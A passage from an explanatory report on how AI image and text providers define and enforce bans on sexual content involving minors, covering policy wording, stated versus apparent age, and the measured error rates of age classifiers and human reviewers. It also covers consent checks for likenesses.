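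Google's wording is less specific. Under its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Gemini should not generate outputs that "exploit or sexualize children." The guidelines do not define a child, but "outputs" is broad enough to include drawings and stories. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from generating anything that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation." Read literally, that would cover a news report about a child abuse trial. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, which would presumably allow such a report.

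The shortest clause comes from an earlier version of the consumer *Terms of Service* of xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. It prohibited "the sexualization or exploitation of children." Since August 14, users have been subject to an acceptable use policy issued under the name SpaceXSI (2026). Runway, which makes image and video generators, bans content that depicts, facilitates or promotes "the sexualization of children," according to McDowell's *Our Approach to Child Safety* (2026).

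| Provider | Operative words | Test of age | Drawings | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "anyone under 18"; "whether fictional or real" | Actual age for real people; stated or apparent age for fictional ones | Covered by implication | Covered expressly |
| Anthropic | "including in fictional settings or via roleplay" | Actual age for real people; stated or apparent age for fictional ones | Covered by implication | Covered expressly |
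| Google | "exploit or sexualize children" | Not specified | Covered as outputs | Covered as outputs |
| xAI, earlier terms | "the sexualization or exploitation of children" | Not specified | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Runway | "the sexualization of children" | Not specified | Not mentioned, but "depicts" is broad enough | Not mentioned, but "promotes" is broad enough |

None of these clauses mentions apparent age. This vagueness lets a provider treat an image as showing a child on whatever evidence it has, but customers cannot tell how the rules apply to adults who look young.

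For explicit images, the guess about age often doesn't affect whether the user gets the picture. Google's guidelines also exclude pornography and erotic content involving adults, and OpenAI's Model Spec permits erotica only in limited contexts, such as science or art. Age still affects what happens to the user. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI commits to banning anyone who tries to generate CSAM and reporting them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. A provider might also allow a suggestive but not explicit picture of an adult and refuse a similar one of a child.

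### When stated and apparent age conflict

Suppose a user asks for a sexual drawing of a character whose stated age is 23 but who looks 12. Another user asks for one of a character who looks 30 but whose caption gives her age as 15. A provider could use any of four rules:

| Character | Apparent age only | Stated age only | Either sign is enough | Both signs required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said to be 23, looks 12 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
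| Said to be 15, looks 30 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The clauses quoted above are broad enough for either sign to trigger the ban, and OpenAI designed an early filter to work that way. In a letter about its first Sora video generator, posted on Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI described a classifier that predicted whether a video depicted someone under 18 or whether its caption "references a minor." If the system concluded that the subject was under 18, OpenAI applied stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content.

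The main reason to accept either sign is that a stated age is much better evidence that a character is a child than that the character is an adult. Someone who wants a forbidden picture has an obvious motive to call the character an adult and can easily do so, while hardly anyone has a motive to falsely call an adult character a child. It therefore makes sense for a stated age of 15 to count against a request without letting a stated age of 23 make one acceptable. Writing "23" under a drawing of a child also doesn't change what viewers see.

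The case for banning the second drawing is weaker. Its viewers see an adult, so the objection has to be that the caption invites them to imagine her as a child, or that the user has revealed an interest in sexual content about children. These are reasonable grounds for a private company to refuse, but they apply poorly to some images. The providers' clauses have no equivalent of the "fanciful" exclusion in the new English offense, so whether a picture of an obvious adult in a school uniform is allowed depends on the judgment of the person or system reviewing it.

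Checking two signs also catches more violations. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator released in April, reports a test in which 685 generated images broke its rules. The check on images caught 598 of them (87.3%), the check on prompts caught 529 (77.2%), and together they caught 658 (96.1%). The test covered every kind of violation, so it doesn't measure how much a second sign of age adds, but the same reasoning applies to age. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* reports that the company also uses classifiers on both queries and outputs.

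Using both checks produces more false positives, because either one can wrongly flag content. OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions, but a user whose fictional 23-year-old looks 16 in the output cannot prove the character's age.

### Prose fiction

A written story has no picture to judge, so rules about age have to rely on the character's stated age, role and description. One example in OpenAI's Model Spec is a request for a story about a "high-school freshman" having sex with a teacher. The request gives no age, but American freshmen are usually 14 or 15, and the recommended response is a refusal. The model may offer a story without sexual detail that explores the psychological, ethical and legal consequences.

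Other roles are less clear. "Student" can mean a child or a doctoral candidate, and a sensible reader would look for other clues before deciding. Stated and apparent age can also conflict in prose, for example if the narrator calls a character centuries old but describes her with the body and manner of a child. The description then shows apparent age as a drawing would, so the argument for ignoring a convenient stated age applies equally.

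OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors is stricter than its other content rules. Its models may translate or summarize some restricted material that a user supplies, because the user already has it, but the Model Spec does not extend that permission to this content. The models could therefore refuse to help a translator with a sexual scene between two 17-year-olds in a published novel, whatever the novel's literary merit. Non-graphic discussion remains acceptable in educational contexts and in people's accounts of their own abuse.

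This goes well beyond the US CSAM laws described earlier, which concern visual material. OpenAI also bans accounts that try to obtain sexual stories about minors, in addition to refusing the requests. It reports those users to the national center when apparent CSAM is involved.

OpenAI also offers developers a separate moderation tool that can flag harmful text and images. Its category for sexual content involving people under 18 works only on text, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. The tool can therefore pick up an age stated in a prompt, but a developer who relied on that category alone would have no check on how old anyone looks in the resulting image. OpenAI tells developers that the tool does not replace dedicated CSAM detection.

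### One request through OpenAI's image pipeline

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published on September 8, 2026, describes a series of checks on each request. A language model first reviews the request. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then monitors the text and any uploaded pictures, and the system analyzes the two together to detect malicious edits. The monitor also examines the finished image before the user sees it.

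Suppose the 23-year-old who looks 16 runs a swimwear shop. She uploads an ordinary photograph of herself, writes that she is 23, and asks for an advertisement showing her in one of her swimsuits. The request is lawful and not explicit, so whether it is allowed could depend on her age.

| Stage | Evidence of age available | What it suggests here |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | Stated age, roles and descriptions in the request | She is 23 |
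| Check of uploads | Her looks and anything else visible in the photograph | She is about 16 |
| Combined check | Both of the above, together with the change she wants | The signs conflict |
| Output check | How old she looks in the new image | It depends on how the generator has drawn her |

The table omits her actual age because none of these stages examines an identity document. OpenAI has not published how the monitor weighs conflicting signs. If either sign is enough, the system would most likely refuse at the combined check, because neither the words nor the photograph would seem objectionable alone and this is the first stage at which it can connect a swimsuit with a person who looks 16.

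If she asked for an invented model instead, there would be no upload to check. The prompt would give only a stated age, and the system could first check how old the person looks in the output. A generator asked for a woman of 23 may draw someone who looks younger, so checking the prompt can't replace checking the finished picture.

#### What the 0.52% figure measures

OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, on prompts written to produce forbidden images. For sexual content, the results were:

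| System | Safe image produced | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

The fourfold fall from 2.07% to 0.52% probably rests on very few unsafe images. OpenAI gives no counts for this category, but all nine percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts for which Images 2.0 showed four unsafe images, Flare two and Sunburst one.

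OpenAI compared the systems with a McNemar test, which uses only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes. If the set did contain 193 prompts, the strongest possible result in Sunburst's favor would be three prompts on which only Images 2.0 failed. If the systems were equally safe, three differences would all favor the same one a quarter of the time. OpenAI accordingly reports that none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant, so the test can't establish that Sunburst is safer, though it may well be.

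The percentages also depend on what OpenAI divides by. In the April test of Images 2.0, the filters missed 27 forbidden images, which is 0.9% of the 3,112 images generated but 3.9% of the 685 that broke the rules. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons and uses tools before drawing, the filters missed 12.5% of the forbidden images. Even so, slightly more attempts ended safely (99.2%, against 99.1% without thinking) because the model produced fewer forbidden images. The 0.52% figure is also a share of all prompts, so it reflects both how the model behaves and how well the filters work.

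It does not measure false positives, so a generator that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. OpenAI's earlier *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) does report on wrongful refusals: the full system scored 88.4% for avoiding them on a manually compiled set of erotic-content tests. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), on its later video generator, also gives results for both kinds of error, but its sexual-content categories cover only adults.

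The sexual category in the 2.5 card also does not separate minors from adults, so the one image that Sunburst apparently let through could have shown either. In both 2026 cards, OpenAI mentions "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors," but it publishes no results from these evaluations and no error rates for age.

OpenAI notes that US law prevents it from testing its models with CSAM, including simulated CSAM, so it cannot measure failures by trying to generate such images. This does not explain the missing figures on age, because a company can use ordinary portraits to measure how often its system mistakes adults for children. OpenAI published error rates for an age classifier in 2025.

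### Rules that do not ask whether an image is sexual

Providers can avoid some hard decisions by restricting all images of children, not only sexual ones. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it did not allow users to edit uploaded photographs of children, but it did allow them to generate new realistic images of children, subject to its other rules. The ban on editing protected real children from having their pictures altered, without the system having to classify each edit as sexual or not. OpenAI also tried to block realistic images of public figures who were minors, since a prompt containing a famous child's name can produce a likeness without an upload.

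This division is sensible because an edited photograph can harm the child in it even if the edit is not obviously sexual. But it also blocked a lot of harmless edits. A parent could not remove a stranger from the background of a birthday photograph, and a family could not restore a damaged portrait of a grandmother as a girl. The grandmother's age today would not matter, because the system classified people by how old they looked in the picture.

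A bar on editing images of apparent children avoids mistakes about sexual content, but its mistakes about age affect more adults. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults who want to edit their own portraits, 50 look under 18, and two of those 50 want swimwear pictures. A rule against sexualizing apparent minors might wrongly refuse the two, while the bar would wrongly refuse all 50. OpenAI acknowledged that its classifier might flag younger-looking adults and said it had tuned the system to treat borderline cases as children.

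By September 2025, OpenAI was using a less absolute rule for Sora 2. If its classifiers detected a possible minor in an upload, the system applied tighter safety thresholds to whatever the user made from it. At launch, the company also restricted uploads showing any realistic person, which limited how often the age rule would apply.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still bars users from editing photographs of children. OpenAI described this as a rule "at launch" and promised to consider allowing such edits later. In the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, it neither repeats the rule nor announces its end. OpenAI could use the combined check in Images 2.5 to judge edits one at a time, but it might use that check only for pictures of adults.

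Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three options for developers using its Imagen image generators: people of all ages, adults only, or no people or faces. Imagen 4 defaulted to all ages, while most other versions defaulted to adults only. The adults-only setting filters out images of children, so it still relies on apparent age. Only the third option avoids judging age, but it excludes adults as well as children.

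An adults-only setting suits a company that makes office furniture advertisements, but it would be useless for a children's publisher or a pediatric clinic. It can also block the use of an existing image. In *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594*, a post on a Google developer forum, a paying customer complained that the system had rejected an input picture under its "Child" category. The customer would need Google's approval to use the all-ages setting, and did not have a support plan that allowed a technical request. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, or whether the picture showed a child.

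These settings may outlast the models they were written for. On Firebase's *ImagenPersonFilterLevel* reference page, Google warned app developers that it would shut down all Imagen models as early as June 2026 and recommended its Gemini image models as replacements. A Google Cloud reference updated on April 1, 2026, still lists an option that allows "images of adults, but not children."

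## How classifiers and people misjudge age

A provider's filters can detect a stated age in a prompt, but they have to estimate apparent age from the picture. Age-estimation software classifies some minors as adults and some adults as minors, and people looking at the same pictures make both mistakes too.

### From a picture to a decision

An age classifier first finds a face in the image and usually rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network trained on photographs labeled with ages then estimates an age from the pixels. Finally, a rule turns the estimate into a decision, such as blocking the image if the estimate is below 18.

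Sandhaus and Keller (2025) explain in *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* that developers can design the network to produce either a number or a category. For the 23-year-old who looks 16, the first design might return an age of 17.4. The second might return a 0.7 probability that she is under 18, which the system would compare with its decision threshold.

Software that estimates age and software built to classify people as above or below an age threshold may differ little in practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked six developers for software that could both estimate an age and say whether someone had passed a given age. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that five did the second task by comparing their ordinary estimator's result with the threshold. NIST found no evidence that a purpose-built classifier does better.

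A network trained on ages from birth records learns to estimate actual age, while one trained on people's guesses learns to estimate apparent age. Even a network trained on records partly follows appearance, because its only input is the face. In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026) tested their estimator on a public collection of photographs that has both kinds of label. Its average error was 4.75 years against the subjects' real ages and 4.22 years against the ages people had guessed.

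Guest, Lievens and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Age Estimation*, list common causes of error, including poor lighting, low resolution, awkward camera angles, cosmetics and tiredness. They also note that developers have little access to photographs of children near the legal age limits. Gaps in training data can cause large errors. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), Nowak compared systems on the faces of children aged 12 and under. Widely used open-source software was wrong by 18.7 to 22.9 years on average, estimating that the children were adults, while a model he trained specifically on children was wrong by 1.9 years. Developers therefore can't assume that a system that works well on adults will estimate young children's ages accurately.

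### Why average error says little about age 18

Developers usually report mean absolute error, which is the average gap between estimated and real age, regardless of direction. Suppose one estimator overestimates everyone's age by exactly three years and another underestimates it by the same amount. Both have a mean absolute error of 3.0. With a cutoff at 18, the first passes every 15-, 16- and 17-year-old as an adult and never flags an adult. The second catches every minor but also flags every adult aged 18 to 20.

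Athar and colleagues show the same problem with real data. They built their estimator for Aadhaar, India's national identity system, to help staff notice people who had declared a false age. On 283,515 enrollment photographs, its mean absolute error was 2.94 years. They then tested it at three ages that affect what people have to provide or can claim:

| Age limit | Average error near that age | Younger people judged to have reached it | Older people judged not to have reached it |
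|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 years | 4.95% | 1.47% |
| 18 | 2.07 years | 5.67% | 2.35% |
| 60 | 3.76 years | 2.59% | 21.39% |

The same model wrongly rejects about one adult in 43 at an age threshold of 18 and more than one person in five at a threshold of 60. Readers can't infer either rate from the figure of 2.94 years.

Even the row for 18 understates the difficulty of the task, because its error rates cover all minors and all adults, including toddlers and pensioners, whom the model is unlikely to place on the wrong side of 18. Athar and colleagues acknowledge that the rates would be higher among people close to 18. When the system gave no classification for anyone whose estimated age was within 1.8 years of 18, the two error rates fell to 2.15% and 0.78%, so well over half of the errors had involved estimates in that range. Aadhaar staff can check documents when an estimate is that close.

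Some of the labels may also be wrong, since they come from declared dates of birth and the system exists because some people declare false ones. Some of the system's apparent errors may therefore be correct results scored against a false date of birth.

The size of the error also depends on the type of photograph. After Athar and colleagues tuned the model to each collection, it overestimated the ages of people under 20 by an average of 0.3 years in identity photographs and 5.8 years in celebrity photographs. They attribute the larger error to celebrity styling. With that average error, the model would estimate a 16-year-old's age as almost 22. Users of image generators probably ask for glamorous pictures more often than passport photographs, so results from identity photographs may understate the errors that content filters make.

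General-purpose AI models that can interpret pictures estimated age less accurately than the specialized estimator. Three of them, with no special training for the task, had average errors of 4.16 to 5.14 years on the identity photographs. This is relevant because OpenAI uses a multimodal reasoning model to check generated images. OpenAI trained that model on its content policies, so it could estimate age more or less accurately than these three.

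### OpenAI's classifier for Sora

The *Sora System Card* (2024), which OpenAI released that December with its first video generator, reports the results of an early age classifier in unusual detail, with raw counts from a test on 4,974 images. OpenAI used the classifier to reject requests to animate realistic images of people under 18, but allowed nonsexual cartoons, sketches and other fictitious images of children. The classifier therefore had to judge both whether an image showed a child and whether it looked real.

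| Images tested | Number | Flagged | Not flagged | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 34 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 1,334 | 97.4% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 727 | 69.2% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 958 | 99.3% |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from the counts. OpenAI printed 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious adults, but appears to have swapped the two.

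The classifier flagged 97.9% of the images of realistic children. Its precision was lower, at 80.9%, because only 1,555 of the 1,921 flagged images showed realistic children. It rarely mistook adults for children. Of the 366 false positives, 323 (about 88%) showed fictitious children that the classifier mistook for realistic ones, 36 showed realistic adults and seven showed fictitious adults.

If OpenAI had banned animating any picture of a child, drawn or realistic, 1,878 of the 1,921 flags would have been correct, a precision of 97.8%. But recall would have dropped to 71.2%, because the classifier let through most of the fictitious children, as OpenAI intended.

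OpenAI does not give the ages of the adults in the test, so the 36 errors are hard to interpret. Telling a 45-year-old from a child is easy, and a test with many 19-year-olds would probably have produced more false positives. OpenAI also does not explain whether it labeled people as children from known birth dates or from their appearance. If it used appearance, the results measure agreement about apparent age, and a real 17-year-old who looks 20 could have been labeled an adult.

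Other systems did much worse in an outside test. Nowak cites a 2025 benchmark by Kireev and colleagues that used varied, captioned images of minors, in which the best of three detection methods found only 75.3% of the minors. The two tests used different images and software, so the gap does not show that OpenAI's figure was wrong, but it is a reason not to expect 97.9% everywhere.

### What a flag means when few images show children

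In OpenAI's test, 54% of the realistic images showed children. The share would presumably be far smaller on a service used mainly by adults, so a smaller proportion of flags would be correct even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same.

If *p* is the share of images that show children, *r* is the share of children flagged and *f* is the share of adults flagged, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

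For realistic images in the Sora test, *r* was 0.979 and *f* was 0.026. Applied to 10,000 realistic images, those rates give the following results:

| Share showing children | Children flagged | Children missed | Adults flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54%, as in the test | 5,255 | 115 | 122 | 98% |
| 5% | 489 | 11 | 250 | 66% |
| 1% | 98 | 2 | 260 | 27% |

Precision falls between the last two rows because far fewer images show children, while the number of adults flagged hardly changes. Most flags are wrong once fewer than about 2.6% of the images show children.

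These results are approximate because the adult error rate is based on only 36 mistakes. Allowing for chance, the true rate for adults like those in the test could plausibly be from 1.9% to 3.6%. In the 1% case, this means between about 22% and 34% of flags would be correct. The adults' ages could matter more than chance, since a service popular with college students would have many more users who look close to 18.

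A flag that is right 27% of the time may be enough reason to refuse to animate a photograph, but it is poor evidence that the uploader did anything wrong.

### A classifier tuned to answer "child"

OpenAI based its next published age classifier on the one for Sora. It introduced this version in March 2025 to check photographs that users uploaded to GPT-4o's image generator. The classifier gave each image one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult or photorealistic child. A picture that showed both an adult and a child was supposed to get the "child" label. OpenAI reported these results from a set of almost 4,000 images:

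| Correct label | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The classifier recognized 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the adults, so it mislabeled about 206 adults. It labeled only about 1% of all images of photorealistic people, or some 20 images, as showing no photorealistic person, so it must have labeled at least about 180 adults as children. That is about one adult in five, compared with one in 38 for the Sora classifier.

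Some of these errors were deliberate, because OpenAI tuned the classifier to label borderline cases as children. But the published figures show no improvement in recall for children, which was 97.9% in the Sora test and 97% in this one. The second set of images may have been harder to classify, with more teenagers and young adults. If it wasn't, the extra caution stopped many adults from editing their own photographs and did not catch more children.

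Base rates also matter much more with this classifier. About 20% of its "child" labels would be right if 5% of photorealistic uploads showed children, but only about 5% would be right if 1% did.

### What NIST has measured

Both sets of results come from the company that built the classifiers. NIST independently tests age estimators, though not the filters that AI companies use. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers have never seen. According to *FATE*, a set of slides on the tests (Hanaoka, 2025), the main collections contain 6.2 million visa photographs, 2.7 million border-crossing photographs, 1.5 million mugshots and 1.1 million photographs from immigration offices.

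The software has improved at a moderate pace. In 2014, the best program had an average error of 4.3 years on the visa photographs. The first report in NIST's current series, published in May 2024, included a program with an average error of 3.1 years on the same photographs. For people aged 18 to 24, Rijo gives average errors of 2.3 to 5.1 years across the six programs and four photograph collections in that report. Even an average error of 2.3 years is large enough for a program to judge many 19- and 20-year-olds to be under 18.

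#### Errors at a threshold of 25

NIST's best-known threshold test uses a cutoff of 25 rather than 18. The cutoff comes from Challenge 25, a policy under which shops ask for identification from anyone who looks younger than 25. NIST counts a false positive when someone below the legal age is estimated at 25 or over. For a filter that blocks images of minors, the same mistake would be a false negative.

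In the May 2024 results, the programs made this mistake at rates from 4.7% to 35.3%, Biometric Update reported. By May 15, 2026, the lowest rate had fallen to 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tabulates this error for people aged 14 to 17, so each error overestimates a teenager's age by more than seven years. A program could avoid nearly all such errors and still often misjudge whether someone is under 18, for example by mistaking a 17-year-old for a 19-year-old.

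The risk also rises steeply with age. With one program, 20-year-olds were about 15 times as likely as 14-year-olds to be judged 25 or over. A single rate for all teenagers is therefore a poor guide to the risk for the oldest, who are the hardest to tell from adults.

Rijo notes that NIST last updated its results on July 29, 2026. The results do not identify one best program. Singal reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (2026) that the rankings change with the threshold, the image resolution, the people tested and the weight given to each age.

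#### The same face on different days

An estimator can also give inconsistent ages for the same person. NIST ran the first six programs on almost 2,000 daily self-portraits that one person had taken over about a decade, always in the same way. Even the steadiest program's estimates varied from day to day, with a standard deviation of more than two years. All six also overestimated this person's age by about five years on average.

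This variation could cause extra mistakes in video. If a filter checks many frames and blocks the video when a person looks under 18 in any one of them, each additional frame is another chance to wrongly block a video of a young-looking adult. OpenAI's output filters for Sora examined two frames per second, or 40 in the longest video the system could make, but OpenAI does not explain how it combined the results.

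Poor picture quality adds to the error in age estimates. NIST (2026) describes its border photographs as small webcam images, often with the head turned or the face badly lit. Estimates from them were less accurate than estimates from office portraits of the same people.

NIST also found that programs estimated age more accurately when they had an earlier photograph of the same person with the age on record. One program's average error fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years and another's from 5.49 to 3.63. A documented fact about a real person can therefore improve an estimate based on looks, but this method doesn't work for an invented person, who has no earlier photograph.

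Ofcom has observed that current methods separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. It would therefore be hard to use software to apply Arizona's law, which has a separate category for depictions of children under 15. Accuracy also varies by sex and region of birth.

### Tests on generated faces

NIST's main collections are photographs of real people. Testing an estimator on generated faces is harder because those faces have no actual age to compare with the estimate.

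Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025), in *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, used the age in the prompt as a substitute. They wrote 12,960 prompts for realistic selfies of people aged 10 to 78, gave them to three image generators, and ran two age estimators on the results. One was a public model called MiVOLO, and the other was JAM, a proprietary model that they also test on real users' photographs. The average gaps between prompted and estimated age were:

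| Generator | MiVOLO | JAM |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Epic Realism | 2.99 years | 3.52 years |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.89 years | 3.58 years |
| FLUX.1-dev | 5.26 years | 4.68 years |

These gaps can come from the estimator, the generator or both. If a user asks for a woman of 23 and the estimator returns 18, the estimate may be too low for a face that looks 23, or the generator may have produced a woman who looks 18. In the second case, the estimate is correct under an appearance-based rule.

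A good part of the gap seems to come from the generator. With the same estimator and prompts, JAM's average gap for ages 10 to 19 was 1.92 years on Stable Diffusion images and 4.80 on FLUX images. For FLUX prompts with ages from 20 to 29, the estimates correlated only weakly with the requested age (0.38), so changing "22" to "28" would not reliably produce someone who looked older.

By JAM's estimates, about 2% to 3% of the FLUX and Stable Diffusion images looked at least 11 years younger than requested. A request for a 28-year-old could therefore occasionally produce someone who appears to be 17 or younger, even if the user didn't want that. Novikov and colleagues found JAM much more erratic on generated faces than on real ones. Newer generators may follow a requested age more closely.

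Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested FairFace, a public classifier, on images from eight generators. They prompted the generators for people in five age groups, including "teenager" (10 to 19) and "young" (20 to 39), and compared the classifier's age estimates with the prompts. Most of its mistakes were between neighboring groups. That was acceptable for their study of bias, but a filter for minors depends on telling the "teenager" and "young" groups apart. The teenage group also includes 18- and 19-year-olds, so even perfect sorting into these groups would not show whether the classifier could apply a limit of 18.

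FairFace was also less accurate on real photographs when they included young people. It chose the right age group 86% of the time in a collection without children or adolescents, but 73% of the time after Wei and colleagues added two collections that include them.

When prompts did not mention age, six of the eight generators gave more than 80% of faces an apparent age of 20 to 39. A provider's filter will therefore process many images of invented young adults, and the younger ones are the adults it is most likely to misclassify as minors.

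A direct test for an appearance-based rule would compare the software's age estimates for generated faces with how old those faces look to a large group of people. Neither study did this for age.

### How well people judge age

Providers and courts use people to correct software and to make the final decision, but people aren't clearly better at estimating age. Novikov and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which Amazon's Rekognition software estimated age more accurately than people did in nine of 12 demographic categories. Sandhaus and Keller put the average error of good software at about 2.5 years and consider it comparable to human performance. Both are passing remarks about average error, so they don't establish whether people or software are better at telling if someone is under 18.

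In *Two Sources of Bias Explain Errors in Facial Age Estimation* (2018), Clifford, Watson and White found that people tend to overestimate the ages of young faces and underestimate those of old ones, and that each guess is biased toward the age of the previous face. Athar and colleagues' software had the first bias too, so a human reviewer may repeat its mistake instead of correcting it. Because of the second bias, a moderator might judge the same borderline picture differently depending on which picture came before it.

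A rule about apparent age is itself uncertain when viewers disagree. If half of a group thinks an invented woman is 17 and the other half thinks she is 19, no further fact can show which half is right.

#### Disagreement among trained analysts

Experienced reviewers still disagree. In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2019), Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues had one researcher and four employees of a British police force classify more than 1,200 images. The five agreed on many images but also disagreed on many. In later discussions, the police employees attributed much of the difficulty to the subject's stage of development and to ambiguous context.

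The analysts were deciding whether images were indecent, so the study does not measure disagreement about age alone. It does suggest that the hard cases mostly involve older adolescents, as they do for software. A second reviewer can catch a careless mistake, but may have no better evidence than the first about whether someone is 17 or 19.

#### Puberty stages

Expert witnesses have sometimes estimated age from the Tanner stages, a five-step scale of physical development during puberty. James Tanner, the British pediatrician after whom the scale is named, objected to this practice in a 1998 letter written with Arlan Rosenbloom, *Misuse of Tanner Puberty Stages to Estimate Chronologic Age*.

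Doctors use the Tanner scale to find out whether someone is maturing early or late, which requires knowing the person's age already. Rosenbloom and Tanner pointed out that no equation converts a stage into an age. They added that staging is less reliable from photographs than from a clinical examination, which makes any age derived from it less reliable too.

The scale is especially unreliable around 18. Young people reach each stage at different ages, and many reach the last one well before adulthood. People then stay in that stage for life, so the scale can't distinguish a 17-year-old who has reached it from a 25-year-old. The scale is more useful for young children, but their ages are seldom in dispute. There is even less basis for applying it to an invented person, because a generator can combine features that would not occur together in a real body.

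#### *Simon-Timmerman*

In *United States v. Simon-Timmerman*, a prosecution in Puerto Rico, five people, including two pediatricians, took an adult performer for a minor. The case collapsed when the performer came to court. It shows that agreement among observers can be weak evidence of age, since all five were responding to the same youthful appearance and whatever misled one could mislead the others.

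The pediatricians also had reason to consider base rates, because the film was a commercial DVD. If nearly all performers in commercial films are adults, most of those who look under 18 may well be adults too, just as most flags are wrong when only 1% of a service's images show children. Their medical training could help them describe how developed the performer looked, but not estimate how many adult performers look the same.

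## How identity and consent are checked

A picture can suggest who is in it, but not whether that person consented. Suppose a 40-year-old woman uses AI to make a nude picture of herself, and a colleague makes an identical one from her photograph without asking. In England, only the colleague has committed a crime. Even a better classifier couldn't distinguish the two pictures, because their pixels are the same.

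A person's identity is at least partly visible in a picture. Software can compare the face with named photographs and suggest a match, if the service has a photograph of the right person. To check consent, a service needs evidence from outside the picture. Consent may cover one use and not another, and the person shown may withdraw it years later.

| Check | What the service receives | What it learns |
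|---|---|---|
| User declaration | A statement from the person asking for the image | What that person claims |
| Block on uploaded faces | A photograph | Whether it seems to show a real person |
| Name list | The words of the prompt | Whether they name someone on the list |
| Likeness permission | A recording of the person and her settings | Whom she allows to depict her |
| Performer record | An identity document and, under some rules, a release | Her age and, if there is a release, what she agreed to |
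| Takedown request | A signed complaint | That someone says the subject did not consent |
| Hash match | The digital fingerprint of a file | That the file matches one already on a list |
| Provenance mark | Metadata or a watermark | Which tool made or edited the image |

### Before generation

The simplest check is a rule that makes the user responsible. OpenAI prohibited users of Sora 2, its second video generator, from using another person's likeness without permission. Such a rule gives the company grounds to penalize a user later, but it provides no evidence about the person in a particular video.

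A user's statement about consent, like one about age, is more informative when it counts against his request. Hardly anyone has a reason to invent a refusal, so a provider can act on a user's statement that the person depicted didn't agree, even if it gives little weight to claims that she did.

A service can avoid having to check consent by blocking uploaded photographs of people. At launch, Sora 2 blocked all video uploads and any uploaded image showing a photorealistic person. This block uses an appearance test to enforce a fact-based rule, so it wrongly rejects a user's own portrait and realistic pictures of people who don't exist, and it misses prompts that describe a real person in words.

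Name lists catch some prompts that ask for real people. OpenAI did not let Sora 2 users generate public figures from text. Its GPT-4o image generator, launched six months earlier, allowed adult public figures by default but let them opt out. Both rules depend on the company recognizing the person. A prompt can describe a senator without naming her, and a private citizen may share an actress's name. Few private individuals, such as schoolteachers, will be on any list. Under an opt-out rule, the company also assumes it has permission until the person learns that the generator exists and objects.

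#### Likeness permission in Sora 2

Sora 2 also had a stronger check, a feature called cameo. A user recorded a short video of herself, with sound, and chose who else could put her in their videos. OpenAI's policy was to block videos of real people who had not opted in this way, so permission had to come from the person shown, rather than the person asking, before a video was generated.

The permission was still general, so a woman who let her friends use her likeness had not approved each scene they invented. For intimate images, such a permission would probably not satisfy the EU's new ban, which requires consent to the particular generation. OpenAI avoided that problem by running additional classifiers on videos of real people to block nudity and "racy" content.

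OpenAI tested these filters with prompts designed to defeat them. The filters stopped 98.4% of unsafe sexual content when the video used someone's likeness and 96.0% when it did not. They wrongly blocked 2.4% of acceptable content with a likeness and 3.8% without one. These figures measure how well the filters recognize sexual content. The system card has no figures on how often someone registered another person's face or how often Sora depicted a real person who had never opted in, which are the errors that matter for consent.

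AP (2026) reported on March 24 that OpenAI was shutting down the Sora app. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on April 26, and outside developers were due to lose access on September 24. Sora 2's permission system was therefore available to consumers for about seven months.

### Records of performers

Pornography producers had to document their performers long before image generators existed. The US record-keeping law, 18 U.S.C. § 2257, requires the age checks described earlier. It also requires producers to keep the records available for inspection and to state on each work where they are kept. These records would have settled the Puerto Rico case without a trial if investigators had found and trusted them. But they document age and identity, and don't show whether a performer agreed to be filmed or to let anyone sell the film.

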